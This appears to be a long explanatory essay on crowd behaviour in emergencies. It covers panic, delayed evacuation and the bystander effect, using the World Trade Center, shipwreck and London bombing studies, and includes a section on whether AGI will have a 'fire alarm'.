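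The sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren and two colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,089 people by telephone and interviewed police and other authorities. They found no panic flight. According to Quarantelli's summary, fewer than 10 percent of the audience believed the broadcast, and fewer than 1 percent did anything in response.

Even if none of the 1,089 people in the sample fled, the true share could be as high as about 0.3 percent. The share of believers who fled is more relevant, and the sample contained at most about a hundred believers, so the survey could have missed a rate of 3 percent or more among them. The survey does rule out the mass flight that the newspapers described. However, neither broadcast shows what people do when a danger is real and they can see it coming.

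### How crowds jam without fear

The psychologist Alexander Mintz thought fear might not be needed to explain why crowds block their own exits. In *Non-Adaptive Group Behavior* (1951), Mintz describes an experiment in which 15 to 21 people each held a string tied to a cone inside a glass bottle. Only one cone could pass through the neck at a time, and water rose from the bottom. In some trials, people who got their cones out dry won a small sum of money, and people whose cones got wet paid a fine. The cones jammed in more than half of these trials. In other trials, Mintz offered no money and presented the task as a test of cooperation. These trials had no serious jams, even when accomplices shouted and swore to get people excited.

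Mintz argued that taking turns benefits people only as long as everyone does it. Once a few people pull out of turn, the others can expect to lose by waiting, so it makes sense for them to pull too, and then hardly anyone gets a cone out. Schadschneider and colleagues similarly argue that in real emergencies it is not irrational to fight for an exit if everybody else is fighting for it. Mintz's participants risked only fines of a few cents, so the experiment shows that jams can occur without fear, but not how much fear adds when lives are at stake.

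The physicists Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic* (2000), removed even the incentives. In their social force model, each person is a disc that speeds up, slows down and turns in response to forces. Some of these are physical, and others stand for what the person wants. For person $i$ the equation is

$$m_i \frac{d\mathbf{v}_i}{dt} = m_i \frac{v_i^0 \mathbf{e}_i^0 - \mathbf{v}_i}{\tau_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{f}_{ij} + \sum_W \mathbf{f}_{iW}$$

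The left side is mass times acceleration. The first term on the right is the person's own effort to reach a preferred speed and direction, and the two sums add up the forces from other people and from walls. The force that person $j$ exerts on person $i$ is

$$\mathbf{f}_{ij} = A_i e^{(r_{ij}-d_{ij})/B_i}\,\mathbf{n}_{ij} + o_{ij}\left( k\,\mathbf{n}_{ij} + \kappa\, s_{ij}\,\mathbf{t}_{ij} \right)$$

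The force between people combines their wish to keep a distance, the resistance of their bodies to being compressed, and the friction between bodies that slide past each other. The last two apply only when people touch. Walls exert the same kinds of force on people.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $m_i$ | Mass of the person | 80 kg |
| $\mathbf{v}_i$ | Actual velocity | Calculated at each moment |
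| $v_i^0$, $\mathbf{e}_i^0$ | Speed and direction the person wants | About 1 m/s in normal conditions, up to 1.5 m/s when nervous |
| $\tau_i$ | Time the person takes to adjust | 0.5 s |
| $A_i$, $B_i$ | Strength and range of the wish to keep a distance | 2,000 N and 0.08 m |
| $r_{ij}$, $d_{ij}$ | Sum of the two people's radii, and distance between their centres | Shoulder widths of 0.5 to 0.7 m |
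| $o_{ij}$ | Overlap of the two bodies, $r_{ij}-d_{ij}$, when they touch, otherwise zero | |
| $k$, $\kappa$ | Stiffness of bodies, and friction between them | 120,000 kg/s² and 240,000 kg/(m·s) |
| $\mathbf{n}_{ij}$, $\mathbf{t}_{ij}$ | Direction from $j$ to $i$, and the direction at right angles to it | |
| $s_{ij}$ | Speed at which the two slide past each other | |

These values show how hurrying can slow an exit. A stationary person who wants to walk at 1 m/s pushes forward with 80 × 1 / 0.5 = 160 newtons, while one who wants to run at 5 m/s pushes with 800 newtons. In a blocked queue, the pushes add up from back to front, and people's tendency to keep their distance can resist about 2,000 newtons before two people touch. It therefore takes thirteen people trying to walk to press those at the front together, but only three trying to run. Once people are in contact, friction resists their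 movement. If two people overlap by one centimetre and slide past each other at 1 m/s, the friction between them is 240,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 2,400 newtons, three times the force that one person trying to run can exert.

When a crowd pushes toward a door, people get wedged against one another and the door frame, forming an arch. The arch holds for a moment, then breaks and lets a group through before another forms. Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room 15 metres square through a door one metre wide. The room emptied faster as people's desired speed rose to about 1.5 m/s. Above that, people left irregularly and less efficiently. Above a desired speed of about 5 m/s, the pressure injured some people, who then became obstacles for the rest. Delay can also cause more delay, because people who have waited a long time become impatient and push harder.

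Nobody in the simulation by Helbing and colleagues behaves irrationally. Everyone wants to leave by the door, and nobody has a companion to abandon. Helbing and colleagues used the word "panic" in the title because they treated wanting to move fast as a feature of panic. Feliciani and colleagues trace the word's spread among crowd researchers to this paper.

In a separate simulation of a smoky room with hidden exits, Helbing and colleagues gave each person a "panic parameter" that set how much they followed their neighbours. People escaped fastest when they partly followed others and partly searched for themselves. Aguirre compares this idea of herding to the long-discredited crowd psychology of Gustave Le Bon. He cites experiments by Haghani and Sarvi (2019) in which people tended to avoid the exits that most others were using, and did so just as much when the experimenters made the task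 more urgent. The arches at the door form whether or not people follow each other, so this criticism doesn't apply to them.

A more serious problem with the model is that Helbing and colleagues "could not find suitable data on escape panics" and set its values from ordinary pedestrian traffic. Even those measurements vary widely. Schadschneider and colleagues report estimates from 3.8 to 10 people per square metre for the density at which a crowd stops moving. We therefore can't assume that the 1.5 m/s threshold applies to real doors. The model shows that a deadly jam can arise without irrational behaviour, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

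### Shipwrecks and a bomb

Shipwrecks provide some of the best evidence against the view that people in danger look after one another. Passenger lists include the dead as well as the survivors, and a sinking ship with too few usable lifeboats meets Quarantelli's condition.

*Interaction of Natural Survival Instincts and Internalized Social Norms Exploring the Titanic and Lusitania Disasters*, a 2010 paper by the economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler, compares two liners with similar passengers. The *Titanic* took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in 1912. About three-quarters of the women survived but only about a fifth of the men, and children also had an advantage. The *Lusitania* sank in 18 minutes in 1915, after a German submarine torpedoed it. Passengers aged 16 to 35 were the most likely to survive, as one would expect if people were fending for themselves. The economists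 conclude that people act on the impulse to flee in the first minutes and need time to return to social norms.

In *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson studied 18 shipwrecks involving more than 15,000 people and found that the *Titanic* was an exception. Overall, women were less likely to survive than men, children had the lowest survival rate, and crew members survived at a much higher rate than passengers. Elinder and Erixson conclude that behaviour in such disasters is "every man for himself". Women fared relatively better when the captain ordered "women and children first", which suggests that the norm depends on someone enforcing it. They found no connection between how slowly a ship sank and how closely people followed the norm, so time pressure may not explain the difference between the *Titanic* and the *Lusitania*.

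Survival rates don't show how people behaved, though. Crew members may survive more often because they know the ship, are often already on deck, and are needed to row the lifeboats. Women in long skirts or holding a child had a worse chance in the water even if everyone around them was trying to help. The *Lusitania* leaned over so sharply that its crew could not launch most of the boats, so there were few seats to give up. A man can also selfishly take the last seat without panicking. The shipwrecks are therefore stronger evidence against Clarke's claim that people in danger normally help those next to them first than against the claim that panic is rare.

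The most difficult case for the view that panic is rare is the bomb that exploded in a room with 80 people in it at the Tower of London on 17 July 1974. D. D. Smith, who happened to be in the Tower, interviewed survivors afterwards. Aguirre reports that Smith found 20 of the 80 had panicked and another 20 had acted in a confused way. Six of the 21 families and groups of friends were affected, and panic sometimes spread from one group to another. People also told members of their own group to stop dashing out of the room. These are one man's judgements about a few chaotic minutes, and it isn't clear how he told panic from sensible haste. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that the rate of panic is always close to zero.

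### The missing witnesses

The Supper Club and Station crowds may seem better behaved than they were because researchers could interview only survivors. But Rhode Island's chief medical officer told Aguirre that the bodies from the Station fire showed no signs of blows or other violence, which Aguirre takes as evidence that people were not fighting to get out. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since people in a crush usually suffocate, and thick smoke kills without leaving a bruise.

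The death rates by group size are more convincing than survivors' accounts because they include the people who died. In both fires, people in large groups were more likely to die, which we would not expect if most of the dead had forgotten everyone else and run. Some of them may still have pushed strangers while looking for a wife or a friend, but neither survivors' accounts nor death rates could show whether they did.

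### Has research defined panic away?

A critic could fairly object that if running is sensible, pushing is competition and screaming is just emotion, then nothing is left to count as panic, and researchers can call it rare without looking at the evidence. Quarantelli himself came to think that social scientists should give up the term. Mawson and the psychologist Jonathan Sime had questioned its usefulness two decades earlier.

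Aguirre wants to keep the term "panic" but redefines it as collective behaviour in which people under threat and short of time follow new norms and form new relationships. Many orderly evacuations would meet this definition, so panic would become common and mostly harmless. This seems no more useful than a definition under which panic never happens.

Panic in the strict sense could have turned out to be common, which partly answers the complaint. Researchers could have found that parents routinely left their children and husbands ran past their wives, but in the fires they studied most closely, people died looking for each other. The complaint is stronger when applied to how people treat strangers. Pushing a stranger in a doorway is a much smaller breach than leaving a child, and the studies of the Supper Club do not establish how many people pushed strangers.

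Clarke resists the word "panic" partly because it shifts the blame onto the victims. When about 130 people died at a football match in Ghana in 2001, reports called it a stampede, but police had fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked. Using the word doesn't have to lead to the wrong remedy, though. Helbing and colleagues put "panic" in their title and still recommended wider exits, fewer bottlenecks and no opposing streams of people, all of which would also help a calm crowd.

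## Why people often react too late

Slow reactions probably kill more people in fires than panic does. Bayat, who works for the Tehran Fire Department, quotes a London fire officer as saying that the reason people die in fires is "more likely to be the lack of panic". Stories in which people sit and wait, like *Leave the World Behind*, are therefore closer to the evidence than stories of screaming crowds. But most people who lose time in real emergencies spend it asking what happened, collecting their things, phoning someone or waiting for instructions, rather than sitting paralysed.

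### From warning to movement

Bayat draws on the fire researcher Erica Kuligowski, who treats leaving a building as the end of a process. People perceive a cue, work out what it means and how much danger they are in, and then decide what to do, and they can lose time at every step.

Someone who is asleep may not notice smoke at all. People who do notice it have to interpret it, and a faint smell of smoke could be burnt toast. Normalcy bias, the tendency to read signs of danger as something ordinary, is hard to overcome because the ordinary explanation is usually right. People who hear an alarm therefore tend to wait for another signal and ask each other whether it is a test. Disaster researchers call this milling, which means looking for information and confirming a warning with others before acting on it. Fire Engineering's *People in Fires* warns that people can spend a long time discussing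 how serious a fire is before they decide to leave.

Deciding takes time too, because people are reluctant to drop what they are doing. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, firefighters found workers still at their desks six hours after the first order to evacuate.

A person who freezes cannot move or decide for a while, even though the danger is obvious. An onlooker may mistake this for waiting for an announcement, and writers often confuse the two. Clearer information helps someone who is waiting but may not help someone who has frozen.

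### The World Trade Center

The best figures on delay come from the attacks of 11 September 2001. NIST, the US government's standards institute, randomly selected 803 survivors from lists of badge holders for the two World Trade Center towers and interviewed them by telephone. It published the results in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communication* (2005).

The first plane hit the north tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m. on September 11, 2001. Half of the survivors from the ground floor to floor 76 had begun to leave within three minutes. On floors 77 to 91, just below the impact, it took five minutes for half to begin leaving, although people there saw the worst damage. The best predictors of delay were which floor people were on, whether they encountered smoke, damage or other physical signs, and whether they looked for more information. Staff in the lobby repeatedly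 ordered an evacuation over the loudspeakers, but the crash had wrecked the equipment and nobody upstairs heard them.

These delays caused few deaths in the north tower, which stood for 102 minutes after the plane hit. NIST estimates that only 107 of the roughly 1,500 occupants who died there had been below floor 92. Nobody on or above that floor could have escaped, however quickly they reacted, because the plane had destroyed every staircase down.

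In the south tower, a few minutes mattered much more. People there had 16 minutes between the two crashes to decide whether to leave because of a fire in the other building. At about 9:00 an announcement told them to go back to their offices. Another, less than a minute before the second plane hit, told them to leave if conditions on their floor warranted it. By then, about three-quarters of the people who had been above floor 78, the lowest floor the plane struck, had already got below the impact zone. About 630 occupants of the tower died, only 11 of whom had started below floor 78. Many survivors said the 9:00 announcement was an obstacle to leaving. Calling it normalcy bias when people obeyed that announcement would blame them for a mistake made by whoever was responsible for it.

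For its study of the World Trade Center evacuation, NIST could interview only survivors, so the interviews make people in the south tower seem quicker to leave than they were. More than 90 percent of that tower's survivors had started to leave before the second plane hit, and many people who had not were killed. The problem is serious for the top of the south tower, but smaller for the lower floors of the north tower, where nearly everyone survived.

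Most people in the towers also knew little about how to get out. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had evacuated. Only 20 percent had known what to do when the alarm sounded, and 26 percent had thought they could escape by the roof. This was a convenience sample, but 17 percent of respondents belonged to their company's fire safety team, so the group was unlikely to know less than other occupants. Two-thirds of the people in NIST's survey had taken part in a fire drill during the previous year, but the drills evidently hadn't taught them much.

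### Daegu and Hawaii

On 18 February 2003 a man set fire to an underground train in Daegu, South Korea, and 192 people died. Most of them were on a second train, which pulled in alongside the burning one a few minutes later. Writers on disasters often illustrate normalcy bias or freezing with a passenger's photograph of people sitting quietly in a carriage as it fills with smoke.

However, the driver of the second train had told passengers to stay in their seats while he tried to reach his superiors. When he finally fled, he took the master key with him, which cut the power to the doors. By the time passengers could see that his instruction was wrong, many of them could not get out, and 79 people died inside. One another's calm may well have reassured them, but they had also been told to stay, and the photograph can't show which kept them in their seats.

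On the morning of 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a very clear warning to mobile phones. It said that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should take shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. The agency posted a correction on Twitter after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send one to phones.

Some people ran for shelter, and a widely shared video shows adults lowering children into a storm drain. They were frightened, but they were looking after their children, so this wasn't panic in the strict sense. Many others milled. Murthy and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed Twitter posts in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat* (2019). During the 38 minutes, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on and looked for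 confirmation. Afterwards, some complained that they had not known what to do. People taking shelter were less likely to tweet, so the posts probably overstate the share of people who looked for confirmation.

Checking was reasonable, since the alert was false and anyone who found the agency's correction could stop worrying. If the missile had been real, people might have died because they spent those minutes checking. Nobody could tell at the time whether the alert was real, so milling is hard to eliminate by telling people to hurry.

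### How many people freeze?

According to many survival guides, 10 to 20 percent of people stay calm and act, about 75 percent are stunned, and 10 to 15 percent do something harmful, such as screaming or getting in the way. The usual source for these figures is the psychologist John Leach.

These shares closely resemble ones that the psychiatrist James Tyhurst published in 1951, after studying survivors of a few fires and a flood. They are a clinician's estimates, not counts from a representative sample. People in Tyhurst's "stunned" group were dazed and their attention had narrowed, but many kept acting in an automatic way, so the 75 percent is not the share of people who cannot move. Half of the north tower's survivors had begun to leave within five minutes, so even if three-quarters of all the survivors were stunned at first, at least a third of the stunned group must have begun to leave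 by then.

*Why People 'Freeze' in an Emergency* (Leach, 2004) attributes freezing to the time it takes to work out a new response. Choosing between responses one has already learned takes a second or two, but working out a new one takes eight to ten seconds even in good conditions, and longer under stress. If a cabin fills with smoke faster than that, someone who has never thought about the exits may die in their seat. This would make freezing most important in very fast disasters and practice a good remedy for it, but it can't explain why people stay at their desks for six hours.

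### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested whether being with others makes people slower to react. They asked male students to fill in questionnaires in a small room, then blew what looked like smoke through a vent in the wall. They stopped each trial after six minutes if nobody had reported the smoke.

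| People in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which a student reported the smoke |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| One student and two accomplices who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to act as a student who was alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). With only eight groups, the true share of groups in which someone reports it could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent, but even the top of that range is far below 98.

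Being with other people slowed students both in noticing the smoke and in responding to it. Students who were alone typically noticed it in under five seconds, whereas the first person in a group to notice it took about 20. Latané and Darley thought that students in groups kept their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare. The students who did nothing said afterwards that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They thought it was steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly. Almost all denied that the other people had influenced them.

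The students who thought there was no fire were right. Students who know they are in a psychology laboratory may suspect a trick, which limits what the experiment can show about real danger. But suspicion doesn't easily explain why students who were alone behaved differently from those who were with others, because both were in the same laboratory.

### What cameras recorded

Latané and Darley began studying bystanders after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 witnesses had watched and done nothing. McGill University calls this a myth. It says that neighbours had seen little and helped as best they could, and that calling for help meant ringing a local police station that did not always welcome calls. The story still appeared in all ten of the most popular psychology textbooks.

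Researchers have since obtained better evidence from security cameras. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues watched footage of 219 public conflicts in Lancaster, Amsterdam and Cape Town. At least one bystander stepped in during 91 percent of them, and this was more likely when more people were present.

This can be true even if each person is less likely to act when others are present. For a group of three to match one person who acts 75 percent of the time, each member needs only a 37 percent chance of acting. In the smoke experiment, the presence of others reduced each person's chance of acting so much that a group was less likely to act than one person alone. A fight is also much less ambiguous than white vapour from a vent, so bystanders spend less time working out whether anything is wrong.

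Philpot and Mark Levine also studied footage of an explosion in an underground train carriage. According to a summary by Lygizou, Zervas and colleagues (2026), some passengers ran or walked away, while others froze, watched, hid or picked up their belongings. A few stayed in their seats to let others pass, though in a still photograph they might have looked frozen. Giving way and protecting vulnerable people were more common than pushing ahead.

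People were more likely to run if those next to them were running, and their distance from the explosion made no measurable difference. People next to each other see and hear much the same things, so some of this may not be imitation. But the finding suggests that looking to others can get people moving as well as keep them seated.

### The fire alarm that AI may never have

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses the smoke experiment in an argument about AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Yudkowsky thinks the students hesitated because they were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, yet people leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky does so too, though he cannot remember an alarm that turned out to mean a real fire. He concludes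 that an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out.

He thinks there will never be such a signal for AI, because people will always be able to argue about what a sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Even the people who build a technology can fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later.

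Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He predicts that there will be "no fire alarm that is not an actual running AGI", and that people who wait for one will wait until it is too late to help much.

In her reply, *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021), Katja Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, accepts that people are often less cautious in company but doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish meals they had paid for. This evidence is mostly anecdotal,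 but the case of the workers who were still at their desks in 1993 also supports her doubt.

Grace thinks the alarms that do get people out work mainly because they wake people up, hurt their ears or have an authority behind them. In another filmed experiment, people sat through an alarm and then moved quickly when someone in a vest told them to. The announcements in the south tower and on the Daegu train are stronger evidence that authority matters, even when it is wrong.

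Grace also questions whether embarrassment is the cause. In an earlier experiment by Latané and Darley, people who heard a stranger having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought four others could hear it too, although none of the others could see how they reacted. Fear of looking foolish doesn't explain that very well. But the two experiments may have different explanations, because people who heard the seizure could assume that someone else would help, while nobody can leave a smoky room for you.

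If people stay put because they take others' calm as evidence that they are safe, a few openly worried people can change a group's mind, even without a siren. Grace expects concern about AI to build this way. Someone mentions a worry half as a joke, others admit they share it, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Grace's examples include the ozone hole and the early worries about recombinant DNA, where a few scientists raised concerns long before most people agreed.

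Yudkowsky is right that people in a group can fail to act on a warning that they would act on alone. His account of how alarms work is much weaker, but his forecast about AI doesn't depend on it. The forecast depends on the history of technology, and he chose Wright and Fermi as examples because their predictions were badly wrong. His best reason for acting early comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and doesn't depend on alarms either. If we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, Russell argued, we would start preparing now. Grace objects to treating the absence of an alarm as a reason in itself to act early, but still suspects that with AI the gradual build-up of concern will come too late.

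### What has happened since 2017

The literal prediction has held so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an undated explainer, lists feats that people had proposed as signs of approaching AGI, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems have achieved them all, but none convinced everyone that AGI was near. In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and have gone well beyond that since. Yudkowsky imagined future sceptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI can now do both, but experts still disagree about how far away AGI is.

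The prediction was fairly safe, though. If even a few prominent people dissent, a sign is no longer one that "everyone knows and agrees on," and hardly anything in politics or science would meet that standard.

The claim that people would stay too embarrassed to act has held up less well. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After that, nobody had to be the first to say it, and by 2026 worry about AI was also common among the public. This is close to what Grace expected. Grace had written that Stephen Hawking calling AI a problem was more like a fire alarm than any technical result was, because someone respected had taken responsibility for the judgement.

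People who hear a fire alarm are supposed to know what to do next, but there is no equivalent for AI. Grace pointed out that people build fire alarms rather than discover them, and proposed building one for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and agreeing on what precautions to take if a system crosses them. Several AI companies have since published roughly similar thresholds. In most cases, the company itself decides whether its system has crossed them.

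## How strangers come to help one another and organize

In Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room experiment, students were slower to act when the people around them stayed calm. Once a danger is unmistakable, the presence of others tends to have the opposite effect. People who have never met lift one another over obstacles, share water and queue for an exit, and within hours some of them are running kitchens or rescue teams. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. The reason matters because help that depends on knowing one's neighbours will appear in different places from help that depends only on sharing a danger.

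### From a shared threat to a shared identity

The social psychologist John Drury and several colleagues have developed the most detailed explanation of how strangers come to help one another. It starts from social identity, the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to a group such as a profession, a religion or a football club's supporters. Everyone has several such identities, and the situation determines which one matters at a given moment. Passengers on a commuter train usually share nothing they care about, so they are only a physical crowd, people who happen to be in the same place.

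Suppose a bomb goes off in the tunnel. The passengers now face the same threat, and they realize that whatever happens next will probably happen to all of them. This sense of common fate leads them to think of the people in the carriage as "us". People care about members of their own group, even ones they don't know or like, and expect the same in return. So each passenger starts to assume that the others will help if necessary. This lets them work together, with one holding a torch while another ties a tourniquet. Drury, Carter and colleagues call the result collective resilience in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019).

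The expectation of support matters because stopping on a staircase to pick somebody up is fairly safe if the people behind you will wait, but dangerous if they will trample you. Mintz's participants jammed the bottle once they could no longer count on one another to take turns. If a shared identity gives people a reason to count on one another, it should lead them to queue in an orderly way as well as to rescue one another.

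Drury and his colleagues also expect greater danger to bring people closer together, provided they believe that they all face it. Theories of mass panic, by contrast, predict that people will compete harder as death looks more likely.

### London, and eleven other emergencies

On 7 July 2005, suicide bombers attacked three underground trains and a bus in London. *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses. Selfish behaviour was rare, and mutual help was more common. Passengers waited in the tunnels for more than 15 minutes before professionals reached them. In that time they shared water, tied tourniquets, removed train doors and left in an orderly way. Some survivors said they still expected to die after the explosions, and that this gave them a sense of unity. That sense of unity was associated with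 helping.

Selfishness was so rare in London that the accounts reveal little about how people who help differ from people who don't. Studying that difference requires a sample in which only some people felt united with the crowd. For a second study, *Everyone for themselves?*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) interviewed 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, including the sinking of two cruise ships, the Hillsborough stadium crush of 1989, and the evacuation of a London office tower on 11 September 2001, when people feared an attack that never came. Twelve interviewees described a clear sense of unity with the strangers around them, and nine did not.

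| What the survivor reported | Strong sense of unity (12 people) | Weak or no sense of unity (9 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A danger that others also felt | 11 | 6 |
| Helping other survivors | 8 | 3 |
| Receiving help from other survivors | 8 | 4 |
| Seeing survivors help others | 10 | 7 |
| People keeping to everyday rules | 8 | 3 |
| Seeing survivors act selfishly towards others | 4 | 4 |
| "Mass panic" | 6 | 5 |

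People at the same event often gave different accounts. Three of the four interviewees from Hillsborough felt united with the crowd, and one recalled that people had stopped being Liverpool or Nottingham Forest supporters. At a free concert on Brighton beach in 2002, some 250,000 people turned up instead of the expected 60,000, and the organizers feared a fatal crush when the tide came in. One woman who had not noticed any threat from the tide complained that nobody had let her go first, and said she had felt she was with five or six friends and the others were "the enemy".

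Eleven of the 21 people spoke of "mass panic", but they used the phrase loosely, to mean fear or as a general label for the event. All of them also described people helping.

With so few interviewees, the differences could easily be due to chance. If a sense of unity had no effect on helping, about one in seven samples of this size would still show a gap at least as wide as eight out of 12 against three out of nine. Helping may also have produced the feeling of unity, rather than the other way round, since somebody who spent an hour pulling people out of the sea may remember the crowd more warmly than somebody who swam away.

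A larger survey, reported by Drury, Carter and colleagues, partly answers these worries. It covered a representative sample of 1,240 survivors of the 2010 earthquake and tsunami in Chile. People who had suffered more from the disaster felt more of a common fate with other survivors, and those who felt this identified more with them. Those who identified more gave more emotional support. They also expected more support from others, and people who expected it took part in more practical work for the community. The researchers found no direct path from common fate to helping, so shared identity seems to connect the two. But they asked all the questions at one time, so their results fit the proposed order without proving it.

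The same pattern appeared in York, where a storm in December 2015 flooded about 350 houses and 150 businesses. Residents said later troubles, including looting and the lack of necessary infrastructure, had also brought them together, which suggests that a common threat doesn't have to be sudden.

### Manchester and the edge of the circle

On 22 May 2017 a bomber killed 22 people and injured more than a thousand as they left a concert at Manchester Arena. About two years later, Hart, Stevenson and Kellezi interviewed 18 residents for *Manchester stands united* (2026). None had been at the concert or knew anyone seriously harmed there, but most had experienced the bombing as an attack on the whole city. They described taxi drivers offering lifts, people bringing food and blankets, and gatherings that went on for weeks.

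The survivors Drury studied mostly developed a shared identity during the emergency, or felt an existing one grow stronger. People in Manchester drew on an identity they had held for years. They thought of their city as a place that takes in newcomers and recovers from hardship, as it had after an IRA bomb in 1996.

One participant, a student of Pakistani heritage whom the researchers call Priti, did not share this identity. She drew a circle in the air to represent the community and put herself and her family outside it. She said that after the bombing people gave her strange looks or kept their distance, and that she stayed away from the public tributes for her own safety.

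Other Muslim residents went into the centre to help. One described charities that took food and water to the crowds to show that their faith had no part in the attack. The bomber was a Mancunian of Libyan descent, and a Libyan participant said that people in the community felt they had to prove they were good people. Some of the helping was therefore also an effort to be counted as insiders, which the sequence from common danger to common identity doesn't capture very well.

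The study can't show how many people felt as Priti did, because she was the only one of the 18 who did. Hart and colleagues also recruited fewer white working-class residents than they wanted. People who answer a notice asking them to talk about Manchester's response to a bomb are probably fonder of the city than the average resident.

### Existing ties and everyday manners

Older explanations of helping do not depend on people forming a new identity. Mawson argued that people in danger seek familiar people and places, not just an exit, and that familiar company calms them. This fits the nightclub fires, in which people died looking for the friends and relatives they had come with. Researchers who study social capital, the trust and mutual obligation that come with social networks, make a related claim about whole neighbourhoods. According to one study that Hart and colleagues cite, Japanese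 communities with dense social networks lost fewer people in the 2011 tsunami and recovered faster.

Norris Johnson thought that ordinary norms persist in emergencies. In the crush outside The Who's concert in Cincinnati, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men, and people at the Beverly Hills Supper Club gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied. On this view, people don't need a special bond with a stranger to help them up after a fall, because they would do the same in ordinary life.

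The explanations differ most in what they predict about strangers. Mawson's theory implies that people among strangers in an unfamiliar place will panic. That is hard to reconcile with what happened on the London trains, or with the 21 interviews, in which most of the help was between strangers. Norms explain behavior among strangers better, but Drury and colleagues object that a theory based on norms must specify which of the many everyday norms people will follow and when. Otherwise it only redescribes what they did. They also point out that interviewees who felt united with the crowd were more likely to report that people kept to everyday rules (eight of 12, compared with three of the other nine). If norms persisted by themselves, a sense of unity should have made no difference. This is a good argument, though it rests on a small number of interviews.

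All three explanations could be partly right. Existing ties explain whom people look for first. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017), a review of 120 documents, reports that rescuers tend to be concerned first for their families, then for close neighbours and then for others in the area. Norms explain much of the queueing and courtesy. Shared identity adds most to the explanation when strangers take serious risks for one another, since neither friendship nor good manners requires that.

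### What memories leave out

Nearly all this evidence comes from people's memories. Drury and colleagues concede that their interviews show what survivors perceived and wanted to say far better than they show what happened. Some of the 11 emergencies had happened more than ten years earlier, and survivors who had done nothing they were proud of may not have answered an advertisement for interviewees. The researchers took a useful precaution by asking about helping before they asked about unity. This prevented the interviewer from steering people towards stories of rescue after they had said they felt united.

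Survivors may also borrow their descriptions of the mood. A teacher from one of the sunken ships and a football fan from Hillsborough both compared it to wartime Britain. Drury and colleagues think that people say "mass panic" because the phrase is readily available in films and news reports. "Blitz spirit" is also a familiar phrase, at least in Britain, and people could use it just as readily.

Kordoni, Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Are we in this together?*, looked for signs of shared identity in what people said during emergencies. They collected 200 remarks that survivors remembered exchanging with one another and trained a program to recognize those that suggested a shared identity. They proposed that a rescue drone could listen to a survivor near an injured person, then either ask the survivor for help or call a professional. In simulations, this drone got more people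 out than two drones that ignored identity. But the remarks came from interviews on YouTube, many given well after the event, so they also depend on the survivors' memories.

The camera footage that Philpot and Levine studied shows passengers helping after a train explosion, but not whether they thought of one another as "us". Hart and colleagues recommend measuring people's sense of community before a disaster and then seeing who helps. This would show whether the sense of community came before the helping, but researchers would have to survey a town before knowing whether a disaster would happen there.

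### Four kinds of group

People who are willing to help still have to work out what needs doing and who will do it. In 1968 Russell Dynes and Quarantelli, two of the founders of the Disaster Research Center, proposed classifying the groups that respond to a disaster by whether they were doing their usual tasks or new ones, and whether their structure (who works with whom and under whom) existed beforehand. *Organizational Adaptation to Crises* (Dynes and Aguirre, 1976) gives an example of each combination.

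| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Existing structure** | Established: city police direct traffic around an area that a tornado has hit | Extending: a construction company uses its workers and machines to dig through rubble |
| **New structure** | Expanding: Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | Emergent: a city engineer, a civil defence director, a highway official and an army colonel coordinate the response to a flood |

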